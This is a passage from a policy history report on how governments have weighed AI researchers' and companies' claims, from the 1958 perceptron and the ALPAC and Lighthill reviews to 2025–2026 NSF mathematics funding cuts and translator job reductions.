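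MacKenzie sketched his curve from interviews rather than measurements, and it doesn't fit every technology. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who studied climate modellers, argued in 2005 that people who build a model can become too attached to it to see its faults. AI developers own shares whose value depends on their product, so they may be less doubtful than MacKenzie's engineers, especially about next year's models.

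People in the trough are more certain than the builders, but they aren't necessarily wrong. In February 2026, an official who believed the companies' predictions about mathematics would have been closer to the truth than Martin Hairer, who knew far more about mathematics and thought it was safe. The trough is a reason for officials to ask the builders what went wrong during testing, but they can't infer the answer from it.

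### Straight to the official

Companies also speak to governments directly, without going through journalists. Nobody distorts the message on the way, but nobody questions it either.

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House recommendations for its AI policy, including a forecast that by late 2026 or early 2027 AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines. The forecast was public and dated, so people can now judge it. It has held up well in mathematics, but it is harder to judge in most other disciplines, where nobody has a test as clear as a machine-checked proof.

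Testimony to a legislature is also public, and members can question the witness or invite a critic to testify alongside them. Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that AI could go "quite wrong" and that the government should license powerful models. The evening before, according to CNBC, he had given about 60 House members a live demonstration of ChatGPT at a private dinner. An honest demonstration can still mislead, because the presenter usually chooses the tasks and the audience sees only a few answers. The Leiden drafters advised policymakers to consult experts instead of relying on press releases, but experts can't check claims made at private events they didn't attend.

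Claims made in lobbying are even harder to check, because American law requires lobbyists to report how much they spend, which issues they raise and which parts of the government they contact, but not what they say. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. These filings show that OpenAI greatly increased its lobbying, but not whether it told anyone that AI could replace scientists.

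Officials then make claims of their own. In testimony in December 2025, the Department of Energy (2025) described an AI initiative with which it aimed to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade, which would require growth of about 7% a year. The disowned MIT study, had it been genuine, would have shown a single gain of 13% to 15% in one company's laboratory, or about two years of growth at that rate. The department presented the doubling as an aim, but a shortened version of its statement can also make it sound like a forecast.

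## How did governments judge AI promises in the past?

Governments have been judging claims about thinking machines since the 1950s. In four cases, enough evidence survives to show what researchers promised, how officials judged those promises and what funding decisions they made. Enough time has also passed to see how well they judged.

### The Navy and the perceptron

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, was developing the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort pictures from examples. The perceptron gives each of its light sensors a number, called a weight. It adds up the weights of the sensors that detect light, and gives one answer if the total is above a threshold and another if it isn't. The version that became standard adjusts the weights after every wrong answer.

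Suppose a perceptron has two sensors, left and right, each with a weight of 0. It adds up the weights of the sensors that detect a mark, and outputs "right" if the total is above 0 and "left" otherwise. When it is given a card marked on the right, it wrongly outputs "left", so it raises the right sensor's weight to 1. It then sorts cards marked on either side correctly.

In July 1958, the US Navy showed reporters a computer running Rosenblatt's method, which the Navy was funding. After about fifty tries, the computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected such a machine one day to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be aware that it existed. Five days later the newspaper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning,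 Massive Computers Said George Harrison*.

The exaggeration started with Rosenblatt, not with journalists. In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) introduced the perceptron as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". In an interview included in a book from punctum books, he was asked what the perceptron couldn't do and answered, "Love. Hope. Despair. Human nature, in short." By 1960 he was describing his subject more modestly, as networks with some features of biological nerve cells, "but not necessarily better".

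KubeDojo's *The Perceptron* dates the Navy's contract to July 1957, a year before the headlines, so the publicity cannot have won Rosenblatt his first Navy money. No outside panel seems to have judged his claims, and nobody compared the machine with people who sorted pictures for a living. That was normal at the time. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* that military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research money in the 1950s and spent comparatively little on AI. The Times put the expected cost of a perceptron at $100,000, while the computer in the demonstration had cost $2 million. An official could reasonably fund such an inexpensive project without a costly review.

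In a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed a serious limit of the perceptron. A single perceptron cannot learn to answer "yes" when exactly one of two sensors is lit and "no" otherwise. Each sensor's weight would have to exceed the threshold for answering "yes", but their sum could not. The threshold can't be negative, because the machine must answer "no" when neither sensor is lit, so if each weight exceeds it, their sum must too.

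Stacking perceptrons in layers removes this limit, but researchers took years to find a good way to train the layers. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, which dismissed learning programs that start from a random network because "none of them have met with any degree of success". Today's language models are enormous layered networks that learn by adjusting weights, and machines built on Rosenblatt's principle can now see, talk and write. The 1958 coverage was still hype, because sorting about fifty cards was no evidence that machines would do any of this, but Rich's textbook would also have misled a student in 1983.

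### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

American officials wanted to read Soviet science, most of which was in Russian. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machine translation might be achieved in important fields within three to five years.

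Ten years later, the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had spent about $20 million on machine translation. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members included David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation. The committee published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966).

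The committee compared the machines with the human translators they were supposed to replace. In one study, readers answered questions about Russian scientific articles after reading a human translation, raw computer output or computer output corrected by a person. The table gives the results as differences from the human translation.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
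| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The committee also printed sample translations. One system translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" literally, as "maritime piglets". Another did not distinguish "onion", the plant, from "bow", because Russian uses the same word for both.

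Machine translation didn't save much money either. The Air Force spent about $36 per 1,000 Russian words on machine translation with human correction, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for contractors. A government service that hired specialists part-time charged $16 per 1,000 English words for better translations. Correcting the computer's text and laying out the pages made up 71% of the Air Force's cost, or about $26, so even with free computing the Air Force would have paid more than the part-time service charged. The difference is smaller than the figures suggest because English usually needs more words than Russian, but the part-time service was still cheaper.

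The committee then asked whether the government needed more translation. The part-time service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The federal employment office in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The committee estimated that the whole country spent about $22 million a year on translation, so even a perfect machine could have saved only a modest amount. The committee also cited studies showing that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less.

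The members considered the whole job of translation and its cost, whereas Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists covered only the reading of scans. They concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". They did not say it was impossible, and quoted Victor Yngve, an MIT researcher who was convinced that it would one day be feasible and economical but thought it "anybody's guess" how soon.

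The committee still wanted the government to fund practical aids for human translators, and to support research on language and computers as a science, whether or not it improved translation. The Academy's science policy committee worried that officials who read the report on its own would cut all funding. It asked Pierce to state what the research needed, and he suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for four or five centres. The Academy printed his recommendation at the front of the published report.

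The precaution only partly worked. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that few American institutions still had machine-translation projects, and guessed that the committee's findings might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Haigh writes that American funding dried up. Pangeanic, a translation company whose account closely follows the historian Hutchins (1996), says the effect has been exaggerated, because some projects continued, including one at Wayne State University in Detroit.

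The committee was right about the systems of its day and about the next couple of decades. Its evidence could not show how long the verdict would last, because the errors of existing programs don't predict later inventions. Later programs learned from millions of existing translations instead of following rules written by linguists, and neural networks then improved them greatly. The Air Force's system translated about 103,000 words per working day in 1964. In 2016, Google said its free service was translating more than 100 billion words a day, roughly a million times as many.

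The committee also misjudged demand, as those 100 billion words show. Its members had argued that requests for free translations did not prove a shortage, since people always want more of something free. They valued machine translation as a substitute for work that translators already did. When it became almost free and good enough, people used it for web pages, menus and messages that nobody would have paid a translator to read. An official who values AI today only by the salaries it could replace would make the same mistake.

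### Lighthill's two months

By the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded much of British university science, was receiving more applications for AI research. Researchers at Edinburgh and Sussex wanted expensive American computers, and the council worried that the field wasn't delivering what it had promised. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid dynamics, for an independent view.

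Lighthill knew little about AI. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) gave the view of "a lay person" who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that he claimed expenses of £491.40 for 39 days' work.

Lighthill divided the research into three categories: practical automation (A), building robots (B), and using computers to study the brain (C). He saw B as the bridge between the other two. He accepted that A and C had clear aims and had made respectable progress, though less than researchers had hoped. He thought B had achieved least and that its supporters had given poor reasons for funding it. Without B, he saw little to hold artificial intelligence together as a subject.

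One of Lighthill's technical arguments was about what he called the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program looking for a proof has ten possible moves at each step. Finding a ten-step proof then means searching up to 10 billion sequences, and finding a twenty-step proof means searching up to 100 billion billion. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill therefore expected faster computers to do little for programs that prove theorems.

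Unlike ALPAC, Lighthill didn't compare any program's performance with people's. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, complained in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill named many researchers but cited no papers. Lighthill did list about fifty people he had consulted, including McCarthy, Minsky and Donald Michie, the head of machine intelligence at Edinburgh.

Lighthill's independence is also in doubt. Agar found that the council had steered him before he began. Haigh writes that the council commissioned him specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticism to a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill might therefore have reached the same conclusion without steering.

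The Edinburgh laboratory had problems unrelated to whether AI worked. According to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025), its members were quarrelling over administration and access to computers, and the psychologist Richard Gregory had left in 1970. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a leading member of the group, sided with Lighthill because he valued AI as a way of understanding the mind rather than as a subject in itself. He left for Sussex in 1974.

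The council handled the argument more openly than most funders would. It published Lighthill's survey together with replies, including a long rebuttal by Michie. In June 1973 the BBC broadcast a debate from the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill and three opponents, Michie, Gregory and McCarthy. Nils Nilsson and ten other researchers at American institutions wrote to Flowers to protest. McCarthy objected that if anyone took Lighthill's three categories seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". None of this changed the outcome. Bushell writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly, and the council's confidence in the field did not recover for almost a decade.

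Lighthill had good reason to discount what AI researchers promised. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted that machines would be able to take over any human function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Nobody was close to that in 1973 or in 1985. In 1986 Lighthill told an interviewer, "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast."

Lighthill's doubts about general methods have not held up. The programs that proved famous theorems in 2026 avoided the combinatorial explosion by learning which steps were worth trying, as mathematicians do, rather than by checking every sequence faster. The same language models write software, translate and answer medical questions, so one general method now serves many of the subjects that Lighthill wanted to fund separately. He could not have foreseen this from the programs of 1972, but two months of reading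 was weak evidence for judging a whole field of research.

ALPAC's verdict was easier to revise than Lighthill's, because anyone could repeat its tests on a new program to see whether scores had improved. To overturn his, a researcher had to persuade the council that Lighthill had drawn the categories in the wrong places. The council changed its policy after another review in 1982. Roger Needham, who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, now co-wrote a paper recommending a significant increase in Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

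### Fear of Japan

By 1982 British officials had another reason to reconsider, because the Japanese government had announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason by logic on many processors at once and converse in ordinary language. The project spent ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

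Foreign governments sent delegations to the Tokyo conference where Japan presented its plans. According to the *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* by Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist, the delegates went home believing that Japan organised industrial research better than they did and could come to lead the world in computers. The European Commission set up the joint research programme ESPRIT, and Britain set up the Alvey programme, which resumed funding for AI.

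In the United States, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford led a campaign for a national response. He had pioneered expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by following rules. An engineer builds one by interviewing the specialist, writing down rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this infection", and correcting those that give wrong answers on past cases. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. He had cofounded three companies in the field, so he stood to gain if the government believed him.

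In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative. It persuaded Congress to fund the programme by promising military uses, including self-driving vehicles. The plan assumed that existing AI methods would work on a large scale once computers became powerful enough. American companies also formed a research consortium to compete with Japan.

No government asked a panel like ALPAC to compare the proposed machines with human experts. Officials treated Japan's commitment as evidence that the technology would work, although Japan's ministry was itself taking a gamble. A rival's spending can still be a reason to fund some research as insurance. If a government sees a 10% chance of losing an industry worth $10 billion, and a research programme would prevent the loss, spending up to $1 billion is worthwhile. But the government has to estimate that probability,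 and a rival's press conference contains very little information about it.

Officials had some evidence that expert systems worked. The computer maker DEC used one to turn customers' orders into lists of parts, and boasted that this system and a related one saved it more than $40 million a year. But the systems' rules needed constant maintenance. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work, which few other companies could afford. Haigh points out that companies that had bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to look after it.

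DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Japan's project ended in 1992 without meeting many of its goals, and the government offered the software free to anyone, according to a news report reproduced by San José State University. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, recalled that critics had first called it reckless for its ambitious goals and now criticised it for missing them.

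Some Japanese writers reject the verdict of failure. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that the aim was to do basic research for the benefit of the whole world, never to make Japanese industry more competitive. That may describe the ministry's intentions, but foreign governments didn't think they were responding to a basic research effort.

The foreign programmes had some useful results. Speech recognition improved with DARPA's funding, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University did early work that later self-driving cars built on. Treleaven credits the Japanese project with making joint research between companies the standard form of government-funded computing research in Europe.

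Computers that hold conversations arrived about thirty years after the project ended. They learned from huge amounts of text, whereas the governments of the 1980s had mostly funded systems based on logic and hand-written rules. An official who correctly predicted that AI would transform computing could still have spent the whole budget on the wrong method.

### Did hype cause the AI winters?

In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale warned a meeting of AI researchers that excessive expectations could "eventually result in disaster". He imagined the big programmes failing, companies losing interest and researchers hurriedly renaming their projects to get money. Some people were already calling this prospect an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. Popular histories now describe two AI winters, one from 1974 to 1980 and one that began in the late 1980s,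 and usually say that both times funders stopped the money after noticing that researchers had promised too much.

Haigh argues that the first AI winter never happened. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's survey appeared in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The whole association grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s.

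These figures show that interest in AI grew, but a researcher can join a society after losing a grant, and membership in an American society is weak evidence about British laboratories. Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories may have suffered, but he doubts that Lighthill caused their trouble, because American funding was changing for other reasons. In 1973 Congress, worried about the military's influence on universities during the Vietnam War, barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military use. Researchers who had received money without competitive review then had to justify their funding, regardless of what they had promised.

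Haigh thinks that hype led to a collapse in the late 1980s, but other things contributed, such as federal budget cuts. He compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people doubted, and university researchers founded companies to sell them. Expert systems faded because most customers couldn't keep them running, while databases became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. This comparison suggests that extravagant promises do the most damage when the product turns out not to be useful.

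In a paper presented at an Archives of IT conference, the sociologist Vassilis Galanos wants to drop the terms AI "summer" and "winter" altogether. They fit some countries badly, such as South Korea, where AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The winters in the United States and Britain were also productive in some ways. Researchers kept working on neural networks under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", and *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ideas.

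Governments could easily cut early AI research because it depended on a few agencies for expensive computers and had almost nothing to sell. AI companies now raise money from investors and have more than a billion users. A government panel that disbelieved them, as ALPAC disbelieved the translation researchers, could cut university grants but would hardly slow OpenAI or Anthropic.

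## Have AI claims changed what governments and funders spend on human experts?

ALPAC and Lighthill doubted what AI researchers promised, and AI research lost funding. Many mathematicians now fear that officials will instead believe the AI companies and stop paying human experts.

Experts' fear of losing funding to AI doesn't show that any of them have lost it. Nor does a cut that coincides with an AI breakthrough, since governments cut research for many other reasons. An official naming AI as the reason for a cut is better evidence, though AI may be an excuse for a cut the official already wanted. American mathematicians have faced severe cuts since 2025, but officials attributed them to budgets and political priorities, not to AI's abilities. The clearest cases in which officials did name AI involve translators.

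### Mathematics grants in 2025

The National Science Foundation (NSF) supplies much of the public money for American mathematics. Mathematicians need little equipment, so the grants mostly pay for students, young researchers and meetings. By 21 May 2025, NSF had awarded $32 million in mathematics grants that year, 72% below the ten-year average of $113 million for that date, according to Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts*. Physics funding had fallen further, by 85%.

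NSF also revoked more than $14 million already promised to mathematics programmes. It cancelled funding for a symposium of the Association for Women in Mathematics four business days before it began. The American Mathematical Society offered $1 million in emergency grants. Some applicants did not know whether they had lost their money, because their contacts at NSF had stopped replying.

The administration then asked Congress for much deeper cuts in the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. The request cut funding for NSF's mathematics division from about $248 million a year to $56.8 million, according to figures in Pierson (2025), *FY26 NIH, NSF, and AHRQ Budget Developments*. That was a cut of 77%, compared with 56% for NSF as a whole. NSF's total fell less because it includes telescopes, polar stations and other large facilities, which the administration wanted to cut less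 than grants. In a similar request a year later, it proposed cutting research in mathematics and the physical sciences by 75% and infrastructure by 40%. Mathematics has hardly any infrastructure, so its total falls about as far as research does, and the larger cut doesn't mean that officials singled it out.

NSF told Scientific American that it had ended some awards because they were "not in alignment with current NSF priorities". It also said that the mathematical sciences were "crucial to everyday society". Neither statement suggests that NSF thought AI could replace mathematicians.

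The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause. The grants stopped in April and May 2025, two months before AI models reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad and a year before one disproved the unit distance conjecture. Officials might have acted on forecasts, such as the one Anthropic had sent the White House in March, but there were simpler explanations.

Some funding cuts came from a series of disputes with universities. In the summer of 2025 NSF suspended hundreds of grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, which it accused of discriminating in admissions and failing to deal with antisemitism. The university's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics and Terence Tao both lost their funding until August, when a judge ordered NSF to restore the grants. Tao was already well known for experimenting with AI, but he lost his funding because of NSF's dispute with his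 university.

Such disputes explain only some of the cuts. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that opposes the cuts, counted more than $3 billion in approved grants that the administration cut or froze in 2025 at NSF and the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. *The Cost of the Trump Administration's Attacks on Research Funding* (2026), published by the center, cites an analysis that found two thirds of the terminated money had been going to public colleges and universities, rather than to private ones such as Harvard and Columbia, which the president was publicly fighting.

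### The 2027 request

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for about $4 billion for NSF in 2027, 54% less than Congress had provided for 2026. By then AI systems had proved some minor open problems. The table shows the requested changes, taken from NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) and Zhang's *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (2026). Changes for NSF's directorates, its main departments, are relative to 2025. The last two rows overlap with the others because several directorates fund AI and quantum research.

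| Part of NSF | Requested change |
|---|---|
| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | Closure |
| Engineering | 75% less |
| Biology | 72% less |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 67% less |
| Science education | 64% less |
| Computing | 63% less |
| Geosciences | 58% less |
| Technology and innovation | 43% less |
| Quantum research | 37% less |
| AI research | 32% less |

If officials had been cutting the fields where they thought AI could replace people, mathematics and computing should have faced some of the largest cuts, because the companies' strongest claims were about proofs and code. But the proposed cuts to engineering and biology were larger. This is a rough test, because budget officials may not compare fields that way.

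AI did affect which fields the administration protected. Its budget request would have cut NSF's AI funding by a third, but AI's share of the agency's budget would have risen from about 11% to about 17%. NSF explained the request by a "constrained fiscal environment" and by the administration's priorities, with AI and quantum research at the top. A mathematician could lose a grant because the government prioritized research on AI, even if nobody in government believed that AI could prove theorems.

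CNSF (2026), a coalition that lobbies for NSF's budget, pointed out that the request would cut the number of researchers, teachers and students whom NSF supports from more than 305,000 to about 94,000. Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ of Trump science cuts* (2026) reported that the administration wanted to cut science to pay for other things, including a $500 billion increase in military spending. Marc Edwards, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech, compared the proposals to an absurd first offer in a negotiation.

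Congress had already rejected the 2026 request. The House voted 397 to 28 for a package that gave NSF $8.75 billion, 3% less than in 2025 (Agarwal, *House Rejects Deep Cuts to Scientific Research*). For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $7 billion, a 20% cut. Its Senate counterpart proposed a modest increase (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 13 November 2026), to $8.8 billion (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). In early December NSF was running on temporary funding that would expire on 11 December.

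The senators published their proposal two months after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the news had not persuaded them that the country needed less science. But their proposal set a total for all of NSF, which doesn't show what they thought about mathematicians.

### Why the grants fell anyway

Congress kept NSF's budget nearly level in 2026, but NSF gave out far fewer grants. By July it had made 2,179 grants since October, compared with an average of 5,865 by that point in 2021 to 2024, according to AAU (2026), an association of leading research universities. In September, awards were down from the 2021–24 average by more than 40% across NSF, more than 30% in mathematics and half in astronomy, according to *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026).

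NSF declined to comment on the figures for individual fields, but reporters found two likely causes, which may overlap. Nature reported that the White House was withholding $1 billion of NSF's budget for a project called Grand Research Challenges. According to an 18 June memo obtained by Science, one unit of the mathematics and physical sciences directorate had a budget 30% below the previous year's $260 million. The memo, sent to the unit's managers, included the instruction "Please do not communicate anything to PIs", meaning the researchers who lead the projects. Unnamed sources suspected that the money was going to X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion programme for independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, according to van Deelen (2026) in the science magazine Eos.

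The Brennan Center says that in 2025 NSF also paid more multi-year grants in full at the start, which can reduce the number of grants without reducing the budget. If a grant costs $100,000 a year for three years, $3 million covers the first year of 30 grants, but all three years of only 10. Republicans on the House science committee could therefore say in June that NSF's total funding was "very commensurate" with earlier years, even though applicants' chances of getting a grant had fallen sharply.

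Joel Widder, a long-time advocate for NSF, calculates in *TIP Was Sold as an Addition* (2026) that the technology directorate's budget rose by 46% between 2024 and 2026, while the six traditional research directorates together lost 16%. Social sciences lost 40%, biology 27%, geosciences 22% and engineering 17%. The other two directorates, one for mathematics and physical sciences and one for computing, must therefore have lost less than 16% between them. The fields in which AI had impressed people most were thus cut less than the other four, which suggests that officials did not cut funding for mathematicians because of AI's results.

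The figures can be explained without assuming that officials believed AI makes mathematicians unnecessary. Astronomers lost a larger share of their grants than mathematicians did, and no AI company claims that its model can replace a telescope. The belief could still have influenced officials who never wrote it down.

NSF issued a call for proposals in mathematics and statistics on 17 August 2026, the same month that OpenAI published its ten results. *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs* (2026) offered $200 million for an estimated 400 to 600 awards and described foundational research in these fields as the "bedrock" of American scientific leadership. Applicants did not have to promise a product. NSF encouraged them to use AI and formal proof tools where appropriate, and listed the number of students they supported among its measures of success.

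The call is the best available evidence of what the funder thinks AI is for, and it presents AI as a tool for mathematicians who still need funding. It is weaker evidence of future spending, because the $200 million depends on what Congress provides, and Zhang reports that NSF's plans for 2027 involve over 30% fewer grants in every field of the mathematics and physical sciences directorate except physics. The people making those plans may also change. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reports that NSF's acting head is leaving at the end of the year and that the Senate has not confirmed a successor.

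### Hofer and the Genesis Mission

The mathematician Helmut Hofer, an emeritus professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, worries more about who makes the decisions than about the size of the budget. His example comes from the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that the White House launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI and supercomputers. The department hopes the programme will double the productivity of American research and development within a decade.

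Hofer (2026), in *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, quotes notes from a National Academies meeting in the summer of 2026 at which the astrophysicist David Spergel discussed how Japan had joined the mission. According to the notes, Japan joined "on condition" that the mission made AI for mathematics a priority. Hofer takes this wording to imply that mathematics would not otherwise have been a priority.

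He then offers what he says is speculation about how the people who run such programmes think. An energy department has engineering goals and deadlines. In his experience, many engineers have felt that they already knew the mathematics they needed. With AI, they can go further and ask why they should involve mathematicians at all, since "AI will do the mathematics for us." If officials believe this, whether or not it is true, they will choose the questions and the standards themselves and invite mathematicians afterwards to check results or look after data.

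Hofer's argument fits some of the evidence. In its 2027 request, NSF highlighted AI, quantum research and biotechnology as priorities for its mathematics and physical sciences directorate, and mentioned mathematics mainly as a foundation for them. For the Genesis Mission, it planned automated experiments and enormous data sets.

However, the Japanese condition is weak evidence of what American officials believed. Hofer knows of it from notes on someone else's talk, and a department responsible for energy and nuclear weapons might have left out pure mathematics in any decade. Japan may simply have asked for mathematics because its own researchers would do well in it. The condition also shows that a government was willing to bargain for mathematics after hearing the same claims about AI as everyone else.

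Hofer wants mathematicians to join these programmes, though some of his colleagues propose a boycott. He argues that if mathematicians stay out, companies and agencies will decide the purpose of mathematical AI without them. His advice would make sense even if no official believed that AI could do the mathematics, because uninterested officials would leave mathematicians out too.

The mission does pay human experts. It supports the work of several researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, including Peter Stone, who heads the computing school, according to Deng (2026), in *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence*. Stone called some of the administration's ways of funding AI projects promising, but found it hard to plan because of everything else happening to grants. Here officials do name AI as their reason for spending, and the main effect has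 been on which experts they pay.

### New money for AI and mathematics

Mathematicians who work on AI have new sources of funding. In April 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called Exponentiating Mathematics. It aims to speed up pure mathematics with an AI that can propose and prove useful abstractions. DARPA calls this AI a "co-author", which implies that there will still be a human author.

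*Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) points out that NSF opened an Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics in the autumn of 2025 while cutting the budgets of all of the new institute's sister institutes. Jeremy Avigad leads the institute and urges mathematicians to learn the technology. This difference in funding is the clearest sign within American mathematics that AI has changed how a funder spends its money. But the institute exists to help mathematicians use the new tools, so NSF expected there to be mathematicians who would use them.

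Private money has followed the same pattern. The AI for Math Fund, set up by the charity Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets, awarded $18 million to 29 projects in September 2025, mostly for tools, data sets and libraries of formal proofs. By May of that year, NSF's mathematics grants were already $81 million behind their usual level. The fund's awards were too small to close that gap, and a topologist who has lost an NSF grant can't replace it with one for building a Lean library unless she changes what she works on.

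The Netherlands has a plan but no budget yet. On 27 November 2026, a week after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two mathematicians who chair a Dutch group on AI and mathematics published *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft for discussion at a workshop on 4 December. They accept that AI can now produce research-level proofs cheaply, but argue that a country still needs experts who deeply understand the mathematics behind high-stakes uses such as encryption and vaccine trials, because society can hold a person, but not an AI, responsible for a decision.

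This argument doesn't depend on AI failing at anything, so it would still hold if AI overtook mathematicians, as Jacob Tsimerman forecasts. But it doesn't show how many experts are needed, and a ministry might decide that a few dozen people could take responsibility for all of its mathematics. Brune and van Erven also want universities to give higher status to people who explain AI's results, which would create more work for mathematicians than signing off decisions would.

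The investor Ewan Kirk complained that money was pouring into AI while the British government neglected mathematics, failing to see how much AI depends on mathematicians. *AI doesn't add up if you neglect the mathematicians* (Kirk, 2025) listed cuts to a programme supporting advanced mathematics in schools and to Multiply, an adult numeracy scheme, and said that ministers had stood by while universities shrank or closed mathematics departments. If he is right, the cuts happened because officials overlooked mathematicians, not because they believed claims that AI could do mathematics.

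### Officials who did name AI

Outside mathematics, some officials have said AI is why they need fewer experts. The best examples involve translators, whom ALPAC compared with machines in 1966. In 2025 Canada's Translation Bureau, which translates for the federal government, planned to cut 339 posts over five years, about a quarter of its staff, mainly by not replacing people who left. It expected departments to order fewer translations as they turned to AI. In January 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, said the fund had gone from 200 translators and interpreters to 50 because of technology.

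Announcements by AI companies probably mattered little in either case. Staff were already using machine translation, so managers could see the demand for human translators falling. A translation bureau can also check machine translations easily, because it employs people who read both languages. These cuts were therefore better founded than cuts based on a press release. They could still be mistakes if errors in official documents turn out to be expensive.

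The US Treasury has cited AI to defend a staff cut that had already happened. By the spring of 2025, nearly a third of the Internal Revenue Service's revenue agents, who audit complicated tax returns, had resigned or lost their jobs in the administration's drive to shrink the government. When members of Congress asked whether the government would collect less tax, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent answered that better technology and "this AI boom" could improve collections. He didn't say that AI had made the auditors unnecessary before they left. That summer the agency asked some employees who had accepted resignation offers to come back.

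The National Weather Service lost more than 500 people in 2025 as part of the same drive to shrink the government, and in August it got permission to hire about 450. The losses could be mistaken for AI replacing forecasters, because they came just as AI models were beginning to beat older methods at forecasting hurricanes.

Companies have reversed such decisions too, sometimes faster than governments. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system that, it said, had reduced the number of calls. The staff union replied that calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. These weren't expert jobs, and the reversal was possible because people could check the bank's claim by counting calls. Cuts to experts such as number theorists are harder to check, because nobody can count how much a country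 loses in a given year by having fewer of them.

Universities have cut mathematicians to make room for AI as a research subject, whereas mathematicians now fear that AI itself will replace them. In 2021 the University of Leicester told its staff that it had to stop research in pure mathematics to invest in AI, computer modelling and data science. AI couldn't yet prove important new theorems, and the university was choosing a fashionable subject over an unfashionable one. Universities also cut mathematics before AI was fashionable. In 1995 the University of Rochester in New York announced that it would close its doctoral programme in mathematics to save money, but it partly reversed the decision the next year after mathematicians around the country protested.

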